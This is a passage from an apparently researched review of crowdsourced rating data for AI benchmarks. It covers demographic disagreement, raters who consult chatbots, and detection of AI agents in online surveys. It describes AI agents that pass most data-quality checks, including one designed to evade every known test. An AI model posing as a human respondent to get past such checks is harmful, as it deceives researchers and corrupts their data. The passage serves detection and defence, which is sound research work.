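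Overall agreement in DIVE was only 0.24, low enough that a project expecting one right answer would throw out much of its data. The ratio of agreement within a group to agreement with raters outside it was 1.39 for Black raters in Generation Z and 1.30 for Black millennials. For most other groups it was close to 1, so much of the disagreement was between people of the same age, gender and ethnicity. Demographic groups are therefore a useful but crude guide to who holds which view.

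A statistical model can also estimate rater carelessness and group differences together. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE by giving each group its own true label for every item. In the model, each rater either gives their group's label or guesses, so someone who consistently sides with their group keeps a high trust score even when other groups outvote it.

Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five ratings for each of 500 items. NUTMEG's trust scores correlated with the raters' true reliability at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE's. They conclude that a project using a standard model could mistake good raters who really disagree for bad ones. The simulation follows NUTMEG's assumptions, which favours NUTMEG.

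Recovering a small group's labels takes many more ratings per item. Five ratings per item were enough to recover the minority's labels with 92% accuracy when it made up 30% of the pool, but even 15 were not enough when it made up 10%. If raters are assigned at random, an item with five ratings has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of having no rater from a group that makes up 10% of the pool. Recruiting a set number of raters from each group, as DIVE did, is far cheaper than collecting more ratings at random.

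The team also trained language models on real data to predict how each group would rate comments. NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than the alternatives for politeness, but no significant improvement for offensiveness. After reading the comments, the team concluded that people disagreed about offensiveness for reasons that had little to do with their group. For example, they disagreed about whether swearing in a friendly remark is offensive. NUTMEG also requires each rater's group, so the project has to collect and protect personal information.

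The simplest safeguard is to publish every individual rating, including those from excluded raters, with the reason for each exclusion. The DICES and DIVE teams both released the ratings of people they had flagged, but few other teams do this. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only two that still had the answers of known spammers and met their other requirements. With all the ratings, other researchers can apply a different rule, count how many people the original rule removed from each group, and check whether those people gave careless ratings or just unpopular ones.

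## Do the checks still work when raters use chatbots?

Most of the checks described so far are meant to catch raters who don't read the items, but a rater can now have a chatbot read them instead. Lin (2026) argues in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* that careful, coherent answers are therefore no longer a reliable sign of good data. The effect on a benchmark depends on how many raters use chatbots and on which tasks.

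### Consulting a chatbot or sending an agent

A rater may do the task but ask a chatbot about some of the items, or may set up an automated agent, a program that opens the task and completes all of it on its own.

A rater who consults a chatbot will probably pass nearly every check. They can see and follow an instruction to tick a certain box. If a translation contains random words, either they or the chatbot will notice. Their scores on repeated items should usually be close, since the same chatbot is judging the same text.

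An AI agent can pass most of these checks too. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built one that passed 99.8% of standard data-quality checks, according to NORC. Agents are easier to catch by how they operate the page, such as their typing rhythm, than by their answers. Behavioral tests are much less useful against a person who reads a chatbot's verdict and clicks a rating by hand.

### How often do raters ask a chatbot for help?

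The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which linked 408 people's donated ChatGPT histories to their submission records on Prolific, a recruitment platform. All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly. The records covered 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

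The team found 12,564 submissions during which the person had sent ChatGPT a message. An OpenAI model read those exchanges and judged that in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total (95% interval 0.72% to 1.32%), ChatGPT had supplied at least part of what the study asked for. The lead author labelled 100 of the 12,564 submissions by hand, and the model's labels matched with a kappa of 0.76. Any cases the model missed could raise the rate to at most 1.76%, the share of submissions that overlapped with any ChatGPT message.

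Most of the workers (68%) had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, but only 13.5% had used it on 2% or more of their submissions. The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate of assisted submissions falls to 0.40%. The help was also usually partial. In 40% of the assisted submissions, workers had a single exchange with ChatGPT, and in the rest the messages typically spanned 29% of the time spent on the study.

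About 53% of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the formats most benchmarks use. About 55% involved attitudes, preferences, evaluations or other personal responses, where a chatbot's answer cannot replace the rater's.

Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment, against 99.7% of the others. They had made payment decisions on 60 AI-assisted submissions where the instructions visibly banned AI, and they approved all 60. Approval doesn't prove that they kept the data, since researchers can pay someone and still drop their ratings. But when nearly everyone gets approved, requiring a high approval rate won't screen out people who use chatbots.

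The study's main limits are that it covered only ChatGPT and only Prolific. More than three quarters of the 408 participants also used another AI service at least monthly, and the 1% leaves out any help they got from those services. Choosing weekly ChatGPT users raises the figure, so Sehgal and colleagues can't say whether it is too high or too low for Prolific as a whole. They also couldn't see whether participants submitted what ChatGPT had written.

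The sample may also be biased, because only 767 of 2,884 eligible people donated their histories, and someone who used ChatGPT to cheat had a reason not to. The team found that donors who later declined to share their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed, but this comparison leaves out the people who never donated.

Surveys give a lower figure for how many workers have ever used AI on a study. In a survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% of those asked directly said they had used AI to help with a study. Others saw a list of statements and reported only how many were true, which kept their individual answers hidden, and this method gave 14%. But 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of these weekly users had used it on a study, as 68% of the donors had, the true share would be at least 43%. This calculation is rough because the donors were experienced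 workers with years of records, but it suggests that many people forget such use, don't count it or won't admit it.

### Why do other studies find more?

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, paid 161 Prolific workers to summarise scientific abstracts. Using a classifier trained on summaries by people and by chatbots, they estimated that 33% to 35% of the workers' summaries were written with a chatbot. The classifier had no data on copying and pasting, but it flagged 55% of the summaries whose writers had pasted text and 9% of the rest, which supports the estimate.

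Much of the gap between a third and 1% comes from the task. The team chose summarising an abstract because it is hard for a person and easy for a chatbot. Such tasks could have a rate of a third and still fit an overall rate of 1%, as long as they make up no more than about 3% of all submissions. Sehgal and colleagues found that help was more common on longer and better-paid studies, and rating work for AI benchmarks is often both. They didn't report a separate rate for rating tasks, so 1% may be too low for those.

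The studies also count different things. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 Prolific participants in which nearly a third said they had used language models in some of their survey work. That share would include someone who used one in a single study out of a hundred. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* found that 45% of participants in a pilot copied or pasted something on one page with an open question, but people also do that for reasons other than using a chatbot.

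### How common are automated agents?

Westwood's agent started a dispute about whether online surveys were still usable. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping a believable account on a platform for months, which Westwood had not shown the agent could do. They also say that Westwood withheld the agent's code, and that a follow-up audit by Westwood and Samuel Frederick didn't disclose its questionnaire or sampling. Two of these critics have ties to Prolific. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, a reply to researchers who had raised concerns about bots, argues that unusual response times do not imply that respondents are bots.

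*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) covers a test of 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The researchers detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. The detected responses were of poor quality, so they looked more like the work of scripted bots than of chatbots. When the researchers ran real chatbots through the survey, the chatbots scored higher than people on nearly every quality measure. A project that dropped its lowest-scoring raters would therefore remove people and keep chatbots.

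In testing, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Prolific built the detector, funded the study and employs two of its authors. Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't released the tool. Westwood's side of the dispute has also relied on software that the other side can't inspect.

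Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, published their materials and tested them on 211 people in person. They found several bad tests, which more than 16% of people failed. They kept five that people rarely failed and flagged any respondent who failed at least one. Together, the five tests flagged 2.4% of the people and every commercial agent working alone.

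The share of respondents flagged ranged from 6% on Prolific, which was not significantly different from the share among people tested in person, to 41% on Mechanical Turk. These figures are higher than Gordon's partly because people who paste in an answer they looked up can also fail the check. The figures are also imprecise because most platforms had 100 to 200 respondents.

Excluding the flagged responses helped. Mechanical Turk's average rating of how acceptable it is to use AI to complete surveys fell from 2.33 to 1.22, close to the verified people's 0.85. This question is a favourable test, though, because people who send an agent to complete a survey would naturally find the practice acceptable.

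An agent whose designer knew all the tests in advance escaped detection every time. It cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so nobody would profit from it at present. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, are not reassured by this, because the cost of running agents has fallen so fast.

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk, the worst-affected platform, on 30 September 2026, and its workers are no longer available through Amazon's own data-labelling services either (Amazon, 2026). Many of the studies described in earlier sections recruited on Mechanical Turk, so their findings about careless workers may not carry over exactly to platforms that check identities.

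### Does copying a chatbot raise agreement?

Language models tend to agree with one another. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), several models labelled harmful posts about US elections more consistently than human annotators did. Raters who secretly copy similar models should agree with one another more than independent raters, so leave-one-out agreement should give them higher scores, as it can for any shared habit. This is an inference, because none of these studies measured the agreement scores of raters caught using chatbots.

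The closest direct evidence is *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), in which 410 crowdworkers marked the themes in quotes from community conversations, with five people per quote. Some saw labels suggested by a language model and others saw none. Those who saw suggestions largely adopted them, which moved the majority labels towards the model's and made full consensus more likely. They failed comprehension questions no more often than the others did, so those questions did not reveal the change. However, all the raters of a quote saw the same suggestions, while raters in a real pool would use several different chatbots and many would use none.

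A simplified calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose ten people rate the same items on a subjective question, and the ratings of any two people who judge for themselves correlate at 0.30. The ratings of an independent rater and someone who copies a chatbot also correlate at 0.30, while those of two copiers correlate at 0.90. The last column gives the correlation between the ten-person average and the average of a very large pool of independent raters.

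| Copiers among the ten | Average correlation between two raters | Independent raters' correlation with the other nine | Copiers' correlation with the other nine | Average's correlation with the independent view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | – | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

A single rater who copies a chatbot's answers gains nothing, because there is no other copier to match. Two or more copiers match each other, so they look like the best raters in the pool, and an agreement cut-off of 0.5 would remove the independent raters and keep the copiers. Copying also raises agreement while making the average rating a worse measure of what people think. If the true rate of copying is near 1%, most pools of ten raters have no copiers. At the rate found for summaries, three copiers in a pool of ten would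 be typical.

Copying a chatbot's answers doesn't always make labels worse. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models agreed with the original human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, while 165 crowdworkers agreed with the coders less. On questions with right answers, a copied label may well be better than the crowdworker's own. Copying does the most damage when a benchmark is meant to record people's preferences or to test AI judges. Schroeder and colleagues found that a model's measured performance rose significantly when they graded it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

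Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose giving raters credit only for agreement that a chatbot can't explain. The project gets a chatbot to label the items and then compares raters within each group of items that the chatbot labelled alike. A rater's score is

agreement with another rater on the same item − agreement with that rater across different items

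If a chatbot calls 100 answers acceptable, two raters who copy it accept all of them. Their ratings match 100% of the time on the same answer and 100% of the time across different answers, so their score, the difference between the two rates, is zero. Two independent raters might each reject 20 of the answers, 15 of them in common. They agree 90% of the time on the same answer but only about 68% of the time across different answers, so they score 0.22.

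In tests on two sets of subjective labels and five models, human labels still correlated with one another more strongly than chatbot labels did, as long as the project used the same chatbot as the raters. A project can't know which model its raters use, and labels from different models usually stay somewhat correlated. The method can catch raters who copy all or some of their labels from a chatbot, but it may miss someone who blends their own view with the chatbot's on each item. It may also penalise an honest rater whose opinions happen to match the model's.

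Tchernichovski and Jacoby suggest monitoring answers across the whole pool, since growing similarity among them is a warning sign of chatbot use even if each answer looks normal. A project that repeats a task every few months could do this with little extra effort, but it would have to rule out better instructions or easier items as the cause.

### What can platforms detect?

Prolific offers separate checks for the two problems. One looks for people using a chatbot for written answers by watching for behaviour such as pasting and switching tabs. Prolific says that 98.7% of its flags are correct, but that figure doesn't measure how many cases the check misses. The check works only on free-text questions, so it can't protect a benchmark that collects only ratings. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved other formats.

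The other check looks for agents and works with any type of question. Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* (2026) promises researchers double the cost of any submission that this check flags. The company accepts no other evidence, so researchers receive nothing under the guarantee for an agent the check misses. Prolific also advises against using the check when participants need assistive technology, because it may flag them by mistake.

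CloudResearch, another recruitment company, requires a government ID and a matching selfie on its Connect platform, and monitors typing, mouse movements and timing. Identity checks make it harder to run many fake accounts, but they don't stop a verified person from using a chatbot.

Projects can also discourage chatbot use themselves. When Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro's team ran the summary task again with 720 people, directly asking them not to use chatbots and showing the abstract as an image together cut estimated use from 28% to 16%. A vaguer request to use their own words had no significant effect. The image would be less of an obstacle now that chatbots can read images. Asking workers afterwards doesn't reliably identify chatbot users, since only 11 of 31 workers whose answers showed clear signs of chatbot use admitted it.

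Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms combine evidence about each worker across many studies, because a few people account for most of the AI assistance. A single project has too little data on any one rater to do this. Stricter identity checks would be a stronger measure but could drive away some honest raters. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect undocumented workers and political minorities to be among the most likely to refuse biometric checks. In Pew's survey, refusing to give contact details was not a sign of carelessness.
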